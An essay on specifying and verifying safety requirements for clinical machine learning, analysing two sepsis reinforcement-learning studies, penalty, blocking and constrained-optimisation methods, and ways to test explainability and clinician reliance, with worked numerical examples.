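### Is a soft constraint with a measure still soft?

In ACCU's *How to Quantify Quality*, the software engineer Tom Gilb makes a good case for quantifying every critical quality of a system. He argues that people lose control of the qualities they don't quantify. He separates the scale, which defines what is measured and in what units, from the meter, a practical way of measuring it. One scale can have several meters. For the trust requirement, the scale might be the share of correct readings that radiologists abandon, and the meters might be a test session and a yearly audit of real cases. With a scale, a hospital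 can tell whether the new version of the model is worse than the old one. Without it, the hospital and the manufacturer have only their impressions, and the manufacturer's may be biased by its launch date.

Full quantification is also fairer to clinicians than it may look. If sensitivity has a numerical target and explainability doesn't, a team that is short of time can declare explainability finished because there is no target to check it against.

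The definition used by S-Cube, a European research network on software services, reflects the opposing view. Under it, a soft goal has no clear criteria in advance, and the people concerned judge whether a system meets it sufficiently. On this view, a number fixed beforehand is a guess about what will matter, by people who have not yet seen the system. They may realise only when they look at real output that the marks on dense breast tissue are confusing, and the form will have no field that covers dense tissue.

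Setting a numerical requirement also involves judgement that the number alone doesn't reveal. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculated that their lane detector might need an accuracy of at least 0.973 if errors tend to persist from frame to frame. They set the requirement at 0.889 after weighing that figure against the car's other safeguards and the validation results. That may be reasonable, but an engineer who receives only the second figure can't tell that they made this trade-off. Even careful people writing about how to specify requirements precisely can get a number wrong. Another of their requirements limits the mean squared error of the lane positions to "less than 0.66 m". Squared errors are measured in square metres, and a limit of 0.66 square metres would allow a typical error of about 0.81 metres, more than the 0.66 metres the car is supposed to tolerate.

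A rewritten constraint is still soft to the extent that people have to judge individual cases. In the rewritten trust requirement, a program can compare the two logged readings with the known outcome and count the results. A person is needed only for the exceptions, so the constraint is much less soft, and this seems to have no drawback. The radiologist's explainability requirement has a numerical rule for adding up the judgements, 90 out of 100, but it remains soft because two radiologists have to decide each time whether a description matches the biopsy record.

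The stronger objection to quantification is that it can leave out part of what clinicians meant. Clinicians who said "trust" may also have meant that they would be willing to work with the model at all, and the new requirement omits this. The team can write another form for it or record that it decided not to, but it should not report that the model has met the requirement for trust. A sensible compromise is to quantify whatever the clinicians recognise as their own requirement, and also let the person named in the form's last field look freely at a sample of cases and reopen the requirement if they find a problem that no number covers. Manufacturers may dislike this because it makes the acceptance rule less final. They can limit the uncertainty by agreeing beforehand how many cases the person will see, and that any decision to reopen must give a written reason and identify a hazard.

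## Training a model under clinical constraints: two sepsis studies

The requirement that recommended doses in sepsis stay "close to clinician practice" comes from a real project. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, found that a published model for recommending drug doses often changed the dose abruptly, and retrained it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, retrained a related model, AI Clinician, to avoid four kinds of dangerous decision. Both teams penalised behaviour that was objectionable on clinical grounds, but both retrained models still showed some of it.

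### Learning a treatment from records

Patients with severe sepsis often have dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids, which fill the blood vessels, and with vasopressors, drugs that raise the pressure by narrowing the vessels. Nobody knows the best doses, but too little of either can leave the organs short of blood, and too much can also do harm.

Both models use reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent learns from sequences of decisions and their results. It needs four things:

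- a state, which is the information the agent has about the patient at one moment, such as blood pressure and laboratory results;
- an action, here a dose of fluid and a dose of vasopressor;
- a reward, a number that scores what happens next;
- a policy, the rule that assigns an action to each state.

The agent treats nobody during training. It learns from MIMIC-III, a public database of American intensive care records, which contains the doses clinicians gave and what happened to the patients. For each state s and action a, it estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect from taking action a now and the best available actions afterwards. Every recorded step provides a target for that estimate:

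target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward at that step, s′ is the next state, γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. Training moves the estimates towards their targets. The finished policy recommends the action with the highest Q.

In the model that Jia and colleagues used, the agent chooses one of five levels of fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor, for a total of 25 possible actions. It earns 15 points if the patient is alive after 90 days and loses 15 otherwise. Smaller rewards along the way depend on the patient's lactate (a sign of poor blood supply to the organs) and SOFA score (a measure of organ failure).

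### The hazard of a sudden change

Two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine learning engineers carried out the hazard analysis. They worked from a workflow in which the doctor proposes a dose, sees the agent's recommendation, and then decides. Most advisory systems give their recommendation first. Having the doctor propose a dose first would let researchers measure how much the recommendation changes doctors' minds, including through automation bias.

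Using SHARD's guidewords, the team identified six hazards in giving vasopressors: giving none, giving one unnecessarily, giving the wrong drug, giving the wrong dose, changing the dose suddenly, and giving the drug late. They skipped the guideword "early" because researchers are still studying whether earlier vasopressors help.

Jia and colleagues then focused on sudden changes in vasopressor dose. Norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, has a half-life of seconds or minutes, so a new dose takes effect quickly. A sharp cut can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp increase can raise it dangerously or disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians therefore usually change the dose gradually.

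The team listed 19 possible causes of a sudden change, including a kinked line, a nurse's miscalculation and test results from the wrong patient. Five were in the model's development: its input features, reward, loss function, settings and training data. Each of these five led to a detailed requirement under the main one, R0: "Sudden changes in recommended dose shall be close to clinician practice".

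To check R0, the team had to define "sudden". The model's vasopressor levels are ranges, and the calculation represents each range by its median.

| Vasopressor level | Range (micrograms per kg per minute) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.002 to 0.079 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.08 to 0.2 | 0.135 |
| 3 | 0.201 to 0.449 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.45 to 1.005 | 0.786 |

Clinicians usually consider a norepinephrine dose above 0.5 high and rarely go above 1.0. Jia and colleagues therefore counted any change of more than 0.75 between consecutive steps as hazardous. Clinicians had made at least one such change for 60 of the 2,160 test patients (3%), while the original policy recommended at least one for 756 (35%).

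The team made two alterations. They added an input feature, the relative change from the previous vasopressor dose, because the agent had been working only from the patient's current condition. They also added a penalty term to the loss:

λ₂ · max(|V_change| − 0.75, 0)

V_change is the recommended dose minus the dose at the previous step, and λ₂ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows as the change rises above that. After retraining, the number of patients with a hazardous change fell to 170 (8%).

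The same group had already reported most of this work in a conference paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Burden and colleagues, 2020), which also contains the last two columns of this table.

| Policy | Patients with a change above 0.75 | Share of time on vasopressors | Estimated total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 60 (3%) | 15% | 7.16 |
| Original model | 756 (35%) | 38% | 10.9 |
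| Modified model | 170 (8%) | 24% | 8.07 |

By estimated reward, the original model was the best of the three. The hazard analysis revealed a fault that this headline metric had concealed.

### Is 8% close to 3%?

Jia and colleagues concluded that the modified policy met R0 because it had cut the number of affected patients by 77.5%. But 8% is nearly three times the clinicians' rate, and with 2,160 patients the difference is far too large to be chance. The researchers had stated no acceptance margin beforehand, so R0 gives no way to decide whether the policy passed. It would have passed a rule that required a three-quarters reduction, but failed one that allowed up to twice the clinicians' rate, or 120 patients.

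The limit of 0.75 also has an odd effect, in that the test counts only jumps between no vasopressor (level 0) and the highest level (level 4). That jump is the largest change the model can make, at 0.786, and exceeds the limit by 0.036. The next largest, between levels 1 and 4, is 0.786 − 0.04 = 0.746, which is 0.004 below the limit.

The real doses behind the medians make this worse, because a rise from 0.002 to 1.005 is a jump from level 1 to level 4 and doesn't count, while a rise from 0 to 0.45 does. A model could pass by recommending a very small dose for one step before the highest dose. In 2020, Jia and colleagues plotted each patient's largest change and described the modified recommendations as much smoother, but they reported counts only for the 0.75 limit. Counting jumps from level 1 to level 4 before and after retraining would have been a valuable check, because the penalty uses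 the same limit as the test.

Another difficulty is that the records are divided into four-hour steps, so the measure is only a proxy for the hazard. If a nurse raises a fast-acting drug from nothing to a high dose in many small stages within four hours, the data still show a jump. Some of the clinicians' 60 cases may therefore have been handled carefully, and a nurse could also carry out the model's recommended jump gradually.

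The test also does not show what would happen if staff followed the model throughout, because each test state comes from a patient whose clinicians chose the treatment themselves. If the model recommends the highest dose and the clinicians gave none, the next recorded state still describes a patient who received none. If staff followed the model, the number of sudden changes could be higher or lower than 170.

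The modification reduced the model's apparent advantage over the clinicians by about three-quarters, from 3.74 points of reward to 0.91 by the 2020 estimates. The change may still be well worth making, especially if the advantage was never real, but clinicians asked to approve it should know about the reduction. The modified model also recommended vasopressors less often, 24% of the time instead of 38%, which probably explains part of the improvement, since a policy that never recommended the drug would never change the dose suddenly.

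Jia and colleagues also checked whether the modified policy relied on medically sensible inputs. They trained simpler models to imitate it and found that the SOFA score mattered most, while gender mattered little. This is reassuring, but the simpler models predicted only whether the policy would recommend any vasopressor, so the check doesn't cover sudden changes in dose.

### Can a penalty on a choice train the model?

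To train a neural network using gradients, the training program calculates how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Jia and colleagues' penalty is awkward to use with this method because V_change depends on which dose level has the highest Q.

Suppose a patient is on no vasopressor, and the network gives level 4 a Q of 10.4 and level 0 a Q of 10.0 (illustrative values). The model recommends level 4, and the penalty is 0.036λ₂. If a small adjustment to the parameters lowers level 4's Q to 10.3, level 4 still has the highest Q and the penalty stays the same. The penalty disappears only when level 4's Q drops below level 0's, so it is a step function of the parameters. University of Guelph MLRG's *Backpropagation Through Discrete Nodes* uses a step function to explain the general problem, which is that almost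 everywhere, a small change in the input leaves the output unchanged, so the gradient is zero.

If a programmer implemented the formula as printed, the penalty would raise the reported loss but not change how the network learns. Jia and colleagues describe the term as penalising the output Q-values when a jump occurs, so their program may do something that the formula doesn't express. In 2020, Jia and colleagues printed the same formula, also without explaining where the gradient comes from. They link to their code, which an assessor would need to examine before accepting the penalty as the cause of the improvement. Neither paper gives a value for λ₂, which would have to be about 28 for one jump to add one point to the loss.

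There are several ways to make such a penalty work. One is to turn the Q values into probabilities that vary smoothly and penalise each possible dose d in proportion to its probability:

Σ p(d) · max(|d − previous dose| − 0.75, 0)

where p(d) is proportional to exp(Q/τ), Q is the value of that dose, and a smaller τ concentrates the probability on the highest Q. With only the two levels in the example and τ = 1, lowering Q for level 4 from 10.4 to 10.3 reduces its probability from about 0.60 to 0.57. The penalty falls a little, which gives the training program a direction in which to move.

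Another option is to let the agent choose any dose on a continuous scale. *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* proposes this because coarse dose categories cause problems in learning and evaluating a policy. The change in dose would then vary smoothly with the parameters, and the accidental difference between 0.746 and 0.786 would disappear. A developer can also subtract the penalty from the reward, as Festor and colleagues did.

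The question matters because the team changed the inputs and the loss at the same time. If the penalty produced no gradient, the fall from 35% to 8% must have come from the new input or from ordinary variation between training runs. Training the model several times with each change alone would separate these explanations. Neither paper reports such a test, so another team that copies the penalty cannot know whether it caused the fall.

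### Four decisions AI Clinician should avoid

Experts who can't agree on the best treatment may still agree that some treatments are clearly wrong. *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), a University of York blog post by Paul Festor and Matthieu Komorowski, recounts how Yan Jia, in applying AMLAS to AI Clinician, identified the agent's lack of hard-coded rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a potential hazard. Festor and Komorowski compare such decisions to a self-driving car reversing into a wall. Preventing that doesn't make the car safe in every situation, but it makes it safer overall.

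Clinicians on the team defined four scenarios, which cover giving too little or too much of each treatment. The table uses mean arterial pressure (the average blood pressure in the arteries) and central venous pressure (the pressure in the large veins near the heart), both in millimetres of mercury.

| Scenario | Patient's condition | Decision counted as unsafe | How often clinicians took it |
|---|---|---|---|
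| A | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor, and at most 20 ml of fluid an hour | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| B | Arterial pressure above 95 | The highest vasopressor dose, above 0.65 micrograms per kg per minute | 2,986 of 118,869 (2.5%) |
| C | Arterial pressure 55 or lower, venous pressure 5 or lower | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| D | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, more than 10 litres of fluid accumulated | The highest fluid dose, above 240 ml an hour | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

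Festor and colleagues acknowledge that medicine has no clear cut-offs for several of these conditions, so they repeated the comparison over a range of blood pressure thresholds. They also acknowledge that central venous pressure is a poor guide to how much fluid a patient needs, though it was the best one in the data. The original AI Clinician made fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but the difference in scenario C was not statistically significant.

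They then retrained the agent with a new reward. Whenever a clinician's decision in the training records matched one of the scenarios, they subtracted 30 points, so the target became

target = r − 30 + γ max Q(s′, a′)

The penalty is part of the target that Q is trained to match, so training does not need a gradient through the choice of action. The value of 30 was found by trial and error, as the amount necessary and sufficient to alter the policy. It therefore reflects how hard it was to change the agent's behaviour, not how much each decision harms a patient. The penalty is the same for leaving very low blood pressure untreated as for giving excess fluid.

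| Who decided | Unsafe decisions out of 984,269 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 | 2.18% |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% |

The retrained agent made 12% fewer unsafe decisions than the clinicians, but the original agent had already achieved more than half of that reduction. Retraining removed 1,150 of the original agent's 20,079 unsafe decisions, or about 6%. The clinicians' counts for the four scenarios add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, which is almost as large as the effect of retraining. Some decisions may belong to two scenarios, since C overlaps with A, but the paper doesn't give the overlap.

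The blog post describes the aim as limiting the agent's action space, but a penalty leaves all 25 actions available, and the agent may still choose a penalised one if its estimated benefit is high enough. The way patients were grouped may also explain why so many unsafe decisions remained. The original AI Clinician sorted patients into roughly 750 states and gave everyone in a state the same recommendation. If the retrained version did so too, patients with pressures of 54 and 60 could share a state, and no penalty could make the agent treat one and not the other. Jia and colleagues had recognised the same need for adequate inputs when they required them to be sufficient to control sudden changes.

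### Two values on different scales

Festor and colleagues estimated the value of each policy, meaning its expected total reward. The estimates were 99.5 for the original agent, 90 for the agent retrained with a safety penalty and about 0 for the clinicians. The researchers concluded that the usual trade-off between performance and safety was "not really apparent here".

These estimates can't support that conclusion, because they use different rewards. The 99.5 counts only survival, while the 90 also includes the 30-point penalties. If one ignores the discounting of later rewards, the two scales are related by

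value with penalties = value for survival − 30 × unsafe decisions per patient

Suppose a policy scores 99.5 for survival and makes an illustrative average of 0.3 unsafe decisions per patient. Penalties lower its score to 90.5, although no patient's treatment has changed. The drop from 99.5 to 90 could therefore come entirely from the stricter scoring, or it could include a real loss of survival.

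Festor and colleagues recognise that the value depends directly on the reward and that a harsher reward was bound to lower it. They could have resolved the ambiguity by scoring both agents on survival alone, and then scoring both with the penalties. In the study of sudden dose changes, the penalty lowered the estimated value from 10.9 to 8.07. These two estimates are directly comparable because the penalty was in the loss function and the reward stayed the same.

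The size of the estimates is another reason for caution. If survival scored 100 points and death scored −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that almost every patient survived, which is not believable for severe sepsis in intensive care. The estimates are more useful as a rough check during development than as a forecast of survival.

### When an "unsafe" decision may have been right

In scenario A, clinicians left very low blood pressure largely untreated more than half the time. Either dangerous neglect was common practice in intensive care, or the scenario includes many patients for whom waiting was reasonable.

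Festor and colleagues looked for reasons behind clinicians' unsafe decisions by training models to predict them. In scenario A, the patients involved tended to be less ill, with lower SOFA scores, lower lactate and no sedation. Their doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure because the patients were otherwise fairly well. The researchers had tried to exclude patients whose treatment was being withdrawn, but they expect that some patients at the end of life remained in the data. Doctors may also use vasopressors to keep blood pressure abnormally high on purpose when the arteries in the brain tighten after a brain haemorrhage.

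Other decisions look more like mistakes. In scenario B, the patients on the highest dose tended to be sicker, and staff may have forgotten to reduce a dose that was needed earlier. In scenario D, clinicians often gave large volumes of fluid to patients who were passing little urine. This is common practice, but it can be harmful and may not help the kidneys.

Because the records don't give the doctors' reasons, the penalty applies equally to mistakes and deliberate exceptions. Penalizing the exceptions teaches the agent to treat patients whose doctors had good reason to wait. The retrained agent recommended more low-dose vasopressors, perhaps to correct untreated low blood pressure. Before setting the penalty, a team could ask intensive care doctors to read the full notes of, say, 100 randomly chosen cases from each scenario. If the doctors considered 70 of the decisions in scenario A reasonable,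 the scenario's definition would need revising, whatever the size of the penalty.

Jia and colleagues treated clinicians' behaviour as the standard the model should approach, whereas Festor and colleagues wanted the model to avoid the errors in that behaviour.

### Blocking, limiting and shaping

With a penalty term, the developer finds out only after training how much of the unwanted behaviour remains. There are three main alternatives.

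Blocking removes dangerous actions from the agent's choice. Instead of the best of all 25 actions, the agent takes the best of those permitted in state s:

recommended action = the a in A(s) with the highest Q(s, a)

where A(s) is the permitted set. For scenario A, the set would exclude "no vasopressor and little fluid" whenever the arterial pressure was below 55. The model would then make no such recommendation, provided that the pressure reading was right. The developer should also apply the rule during training, by taking the maximum in the target only over permitted actions. Otherwise the agent's estimates will count on later doses that the rule is going to refuse.

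Blocking works only as well as the rule it enforces. It would make the system recommend treatment for a dying patient whose doctors had decided against it, unless the system could decline to make a recommendation and leave the decision to them. Blocking could also reduce the model's rate of sudden dose changes to zero, but the clinicians' rate was 3%, and some of those 60 patients may have collapsed and needed a high dose immediately.

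If the requirement is about a rate, constrained optimisation fits better. Let J(π) be the expected reward of policy π, C(π) the share of patients with a sudden change, and d the highest acceptable share. The problem is then

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A standard way to solve it uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which works as an adjustable price:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The training program alternates between improving the policy at the current price and updating the price:

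new λ = max(0, λ + η (C(π) − d))

where η sets how fast the price moves. Suppose d is 0.03, the policy's rate is 0.08 and η is 10 (illustrative values). The excess is 0.05, so λ rises by 0.5, and it goes on rising until the rate reaches the limit. If the rate falls below the limit, λ comes down again. With a fixed λ, the method would be an ordinary penalty. The difference is that clinicians choose the rate and the program looks for the price, which saves the trial and error.

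The final λ approximates the rate at which estimated reward would rise if the limit were relaxed. If λ settles at 40, relaxing the limit from 3% to 4% would gain about 40 × 0.01 = 0.4 points. Clinicians can then discuss whether the limit is worth the lost reward. "Close to clinician practice" can be written as a limit of this kind, but somebody has to choose d, the number missing from R0.

Such a limit applies to an average over patients, so high-risk groups need their own limits, just as the rare cancer needed its own sensitivity figure. The program also estimates the rate from past records, so the developer still has to check that rate on new patients. Like a penalty, the cost must either be differentiable or be included in the reward.

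The third alternative, a monotonic constraint, concerns predictions rather than treatment choices. It forces a predicted risk f to rise, or at least not fall, as a given input rises:

f(x) ≤ f(x′) whenever xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ and all other inputs are equal

For example, a developer may want the predicted risk of death never to fall when lactate rises. In logistic regression, writing the weight on lactate as eᵛ guarantees this, because eᵛ is positive for any value of v. In a neural network, the developer can keep all the weights between that input and the output non-negative and use only activation functions that never decrease. Either way, the property holds for every possible patient by construction, so no test is needed to establish it.

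A monotonic constraint is appropriate only when the medical relationship runs in one direction. It would be wrong for blood pressure, which can be dangerous at either extreme. The constraint also fixes only the direction of an effect. In the pneumonia records, where asthma appeared protective, it could have stopped asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but it could not have shown how high the risk would be without intensive care.

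| Method | When it suits | When it fails | Illustrative use in the breast screening model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty term | The behaviour is undesirable but sometimes justified | The behaviour must never occur, or the penalty gives training no gradient | Discourage changes in the score when the image gets slightly brighter |
| Blocking | The danger is clear at the moment of decision and a safe alternative exists | The rule has legitimate exceptions or depends on unreliable readings | Never return "no recall" for an image the software has marked as unreadable |
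| Limit with a multiplier | Clinicians can agree on an acceptable rate | An average conceals harm to a small group | Find as many cancers as possible while flagging at most 5% of healthy women |
| Monotonic constraint | Medicine settles the direction of an effect | The effect reverses over part of the range | An increase in the measured size of a suspicious mass shall not lower the score |

A developer can combine these methods. For sudden dose changes, the best combination is probably a limit on the rate of change and a request for the doctor's confirmation before any jump to the highest dose. In the four scenarios, it would be safer for the system to raise an alarm and leave the dose to the doctor, because clinicians took the "unsafe" decision in more than half of the cases in scenarios A and C. Blocking would be the obvious choice if every case were "unquestionably dangerous", as the blog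 post calls the scenarios.

### Can anyone learn treatment from records?

Constrained systems for sepsis were still mostly a proposal in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a review published that May (Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues, 2026), recommends that future work on fluids and vasopressors prioritize "constraint-aware" systems supervised by clinicians. It says these systems should offer a range of doses with a physiological reason, instead of an instruction. A range would also let the clinician change the dose gradually.

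The review gives two examples of how a calculation can include constraints. Gupta and colleagues used the records of 1,122 intensive care patients to search for the fluid dose that would most reduce the predicted risk of death, within limits and with input from physicians. The recommended doses lowered predicted mortality by about 22% compared with the treatment patients actually received. But the researchers' own model made this prediction, and no patient was given the recommended dose.

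Estiri and colleagues used model predictive control, in which a program predicts how blood pressure will respond to different infusions, chooses the best sequence and recalculates as new readings arrive. Their data came from sheep with blood loss, a different problem from sepsis. Nguyen and colleagues find the approach attractive because developers can set explicit limits, for example on the vasopressor dose or total fluid.

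Researchers still use the older design. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management* (Purwanti, Kasih and Arisgraha, 2026) applies a dueling double deep Q-network, which is closely related to the network that Jia and colleagues modified. Criticism of this way of learning therefore still matters, and constraints address only part of it.

The most serious objection is unmeasured confounding. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient looks grey and clammy, gives a high dose of vasopressor, and the patient dies. The database has no field for the patient's appearance, so the agent may learn that the high dose was harmful. Reinforcement learning from records assumes that the data include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. Nguyen and colleagues say this is rarely true, and conclude that most of the resulting recommendations are hypotheses to test. A penalty or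 a block can rule out particular mistakes, but the other recommendations still depend on this assumption.

The evaluation has the same problem. In 2020, Jia and colleagues plotted mortality against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose the model recommended. Mortality was lowest where there was no difference, which they took as a sign that the model was valid. The pattern held for both the original and the modified policy, although one recommended vasopressors 38% of the time and the other 24%, so it can't show which policy is better. It could also arise because clinicians and models agree most often on straightforward patients, who are more likely to survive anyway.

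In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues note that researchers can evaluate a game-playing agent by letting it play, but following an untested policy on patients could be unsafe. They therefore argue that developers need to understand how sensitive a policy is to the many choices made in building it. The missing comparison between the new input and the penalty is an example of a gap in that understanding. If small design choices substantially change the recommended doses, the records alone probably don't determine the right treatment.

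Randomised trials would be much stronger evidence, but systems like AI Clinician lack them, which Nguyen and colleagues describe as a major barrier to adoption. The fluid trials they discuss also give reason to doubt large estimated gains. Comparisons of restrictive and liberal fluid strategies after initial treatment found no difference in mortality. But ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 found that a personalised approach, in which clinicians gave extra fluid only to patients who responded to it, shortened organ support. Fitting the dose to the patient may therefore help, even if past records can't reliably show which dose is right.

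The best argument for learning from records is that it can suggest treatments worth testing. A trial can compare only a few strategies, while a database contains hundreds of thousands of decisions. Jia and colleagues present their analysis as a way to reduce risk before a pilot study, and a policy with fewer sudden changes suits that purpose better than the original. Festor and Komorowski planned to test AI Clinician next in a simulated intensive care unit, where they could observe how doctors respond to its recommendations without putting patients at risk.

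## Testing explainability, reliance and usability with clinicians

Festor and Komorowski tested their work in a simulated intensive care unit, where doctors stopped most but not all of the dangerous advice an AI system gave them. Experts reading the same advice in an office could have recognised the danger, but their review could not have shown how often a colleague at the bedside would fail to stop it. The right test therefore depends on whether a requirement concerns the output, the clinician's decision or the working product. The failures in this table are illustrative examples for the second reader.

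| Method | What it can show | Who takes part | What the team records | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert review | Whether outputs make clinical sense | Clinicians who did not build the model | A verdict on each output, with a reason | Reviewers see no reason for recall in more than 10 of 100 marked regions |
| Scripted scenarios | Whether outputs change decisions for better or worse | Clinicians like the intended users | Decisions before and after seeing the output | Readers abandon more than 10 of 200 correct readings when the model is wrong |
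| Simulation | Whether those decisions hold up among colleagues and equipment | Intended users in a replica of their workplace | Decisions, requests for help, attention | A colleague talks a reader out of a correct recall |
| Usability testing | Whether people can operate the product safely | Each group of intended users | Errors, near misses and their causes | A reader takes an unread case for "no recall" |

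### Expert review of outputs

Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, applied expert review to a neural network that predicts whether an intensive care patient will be ready to come off a ventilator within the hour. They calculated how much each of its 25 inputs contributed to the predictions on average, then compared the ranking with the medical literature and clinicians' opinions. The patient's level of sedation came first, followed by the oxygen concentration and the ventilator mode. Ethnicity, gender and age contributed little. The ranking matched what clinicians expected.

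The result is reassuring, but the researchers did not say beforehand which rankings would count as a failure. A ranking can also look plausible even when the model is wrong. In the pneumonia records, asthma would probably have ranked as an important input, and a chest physician would have agreed. The fault was that asthma lowered the predicted risk, and a ranking based only on the size of each input's effect does not show its direction.

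Reviewers can learn more from counterfactuals, which are small changes to a patient's data that would reverse the prediction. For one patient, Jia and colleagues found that five changes were enough to turn "continue ventilation" into "ready". They took the number of changes as a sign that the model was robust for this patient, but acknowledged that one patient is too few to judge the whole model. One set of changes included a successful breathing trial, which makes sense, but also faster breathing and less oxygen in the blood, and a clinician might well ask why those should help to make a patient ready.

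### When two reviewers disagree

Suppose two radiologists separately accept or reject the same 100 marked regions from the second reader. The numbers are illustrative.

| | B accepts | B rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A accepts | 80 | 8 | 88 |
| A rejects | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Total | 87 | 13 | 100 |

They agree on 85 regions, so raw agreement is 85%. But two people who accept nearly everything will agree often even if they choose their rejections at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

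κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each reviewer accepts. Here

pₑ = 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13 ≈ 0.78

κ ≈ (0.85 − 0.78) / (1 − 0.78) ≈ 0.31

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. With only 100 regions, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 0.58.

Rare rejections lower kappa because they raise the agreement expected by chance. These two radiologists would agree on 78 of the 100 regions by chance. They agreed on 85, which is about seven of the 22 further agreements possible. If they had jointly accepted 43 regions and jointly rejected 42, with the same 15 disagreements, raw agreement would still be 85% but kappa would be 0.70. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless.

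It does point to a real problem in this case. The two radiologists made 25 rejections in total, and only ten of these (40%, five by each) were of regions that both rejected. They agree about which outputs are acceptable but not about which are unacceptable, and the review was meant to find the unacceptable ones. The team should report the 40% agreement on rejections beside kappa and the raw agreement.

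The disagreement can also decide whether the model is accepted. If a region fails only when both radiologists reject it, 95 of the 100 regions pass, but if one rejection is enough, 80 pass. The model would meet an acceptance threshold of at least 90 in the first case and miss it in the second. The acceptance rule therefore has to specify how to combine the verdicts, and it has to be set before anyone sees them.

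After the review, each radiologist should explain her verdict on the 15 disputed regions. Some disagreements will come from slips, which the radiologist who made them can correct. Others will come from different understandings of "recognisable", and for these the team should reword the criterion and try it on new regions. Rating the same regions again would mostly test whether the radiologists remember the discussion.

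A real clinical difference needs to be handled differently. One radiologist may want the mark to cover the whole suspicious area, while the other wants it small because a large mark hides tissue she needs to see. More discussion might make one of them give way, but that would raise kappa without making either mark safer. It is better to record both positions, try both kinds of mark in scenarios with readers, and let the person named in the acceptance rule choose. Dropping the disputed regions from the count would be the worst solution, because they are the most likely to cause trouble in use.

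### Scripted scenarios

In a scripted scenario, a clinician reads a prepared case and makes a decision, then sees the model's output and decides again. The researcher can then calculate how far the advice moved her:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

If a hypothetical doctor would give 0.2 units of a drug but settles on 0.35 after seeing advice to give 0.8, the advice has an influence of 0.25 because she moved a quarter of the way towards it. An influence of zero means she ignored the advice, and one means she adopted it.

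Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, compared groups of decisions instead. They gave 86 intensive care doctors 16 sepsis cases each, from a pool of 24, and asked for doses of fluid and vasopressor. Depending on the case, the doctor saw one of four things:

- only the patient's data;
- the doses that other doctors had prescribed;
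- an AI suggestion;
- an AI suggestion with a list of the data that had influenced it most.

AI advice without an explanation changed doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with the doses they chose without advice. Advice with an explanation changed them by 85 ml an hour. For vasopressors, the change was 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute with or without the explanation. The advice therefore influenced doctors, but the explanation did not add to its influence. This may be partly because, as some doctors commented, the listed reasons seemed physiologically implausible.

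The study could not show whether the advice improved the doses, because nobody knows the right dose in sepsis. A team in this position can use an expert panel as the reference. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, a clinician's insulin dose counted as agreeing with the panel's if it changed in the same direction and differed by at most 20%. The drawback of such a rule is that it counts a clinician who is better than the panel as wrong.

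The result may also depend on what the team tells participants about the model. In the 2026 experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI's suggestions. The researchers had not said whether the AI had been validated, and they suspect the physicians assumed it had. A manufacturer should therefore give participants the description that will appear in the product's instructions, and keep a record of it.

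Researchers often use written cases, partly because they are cheap and easy to standardise. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on diagnostic support from language models comes from static cases or structured tasks. In a consultation, the doctor is still gathering information when the model makes a suggestion, so the suggestion can affect which questions she asks as well as her final answer.

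### Simulation with clinicians

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors through six simulated sepsis cases each. The room had a mannequin, a working monitor and a paper chart, and a researcher played the nurse. Each doctor examined the patient, chose doses for the next hour, saw the AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation, and chose again. The researchers wrote the fictitious AI's advice themselves and made two of each doctor's six recommendations unsafe through extreme over- or underdosing.

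They also asked whether the doctor would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically. This was a good question because a doctor may disagree with a dose without thinking it endangers the patient.

| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor would stop it | 83% | 29% |
| Doctor would stop it or asked for a senior opinion | 92% | Not reported |
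| Doctor asked for a senior opinion after seeing it | 57% | 36% |

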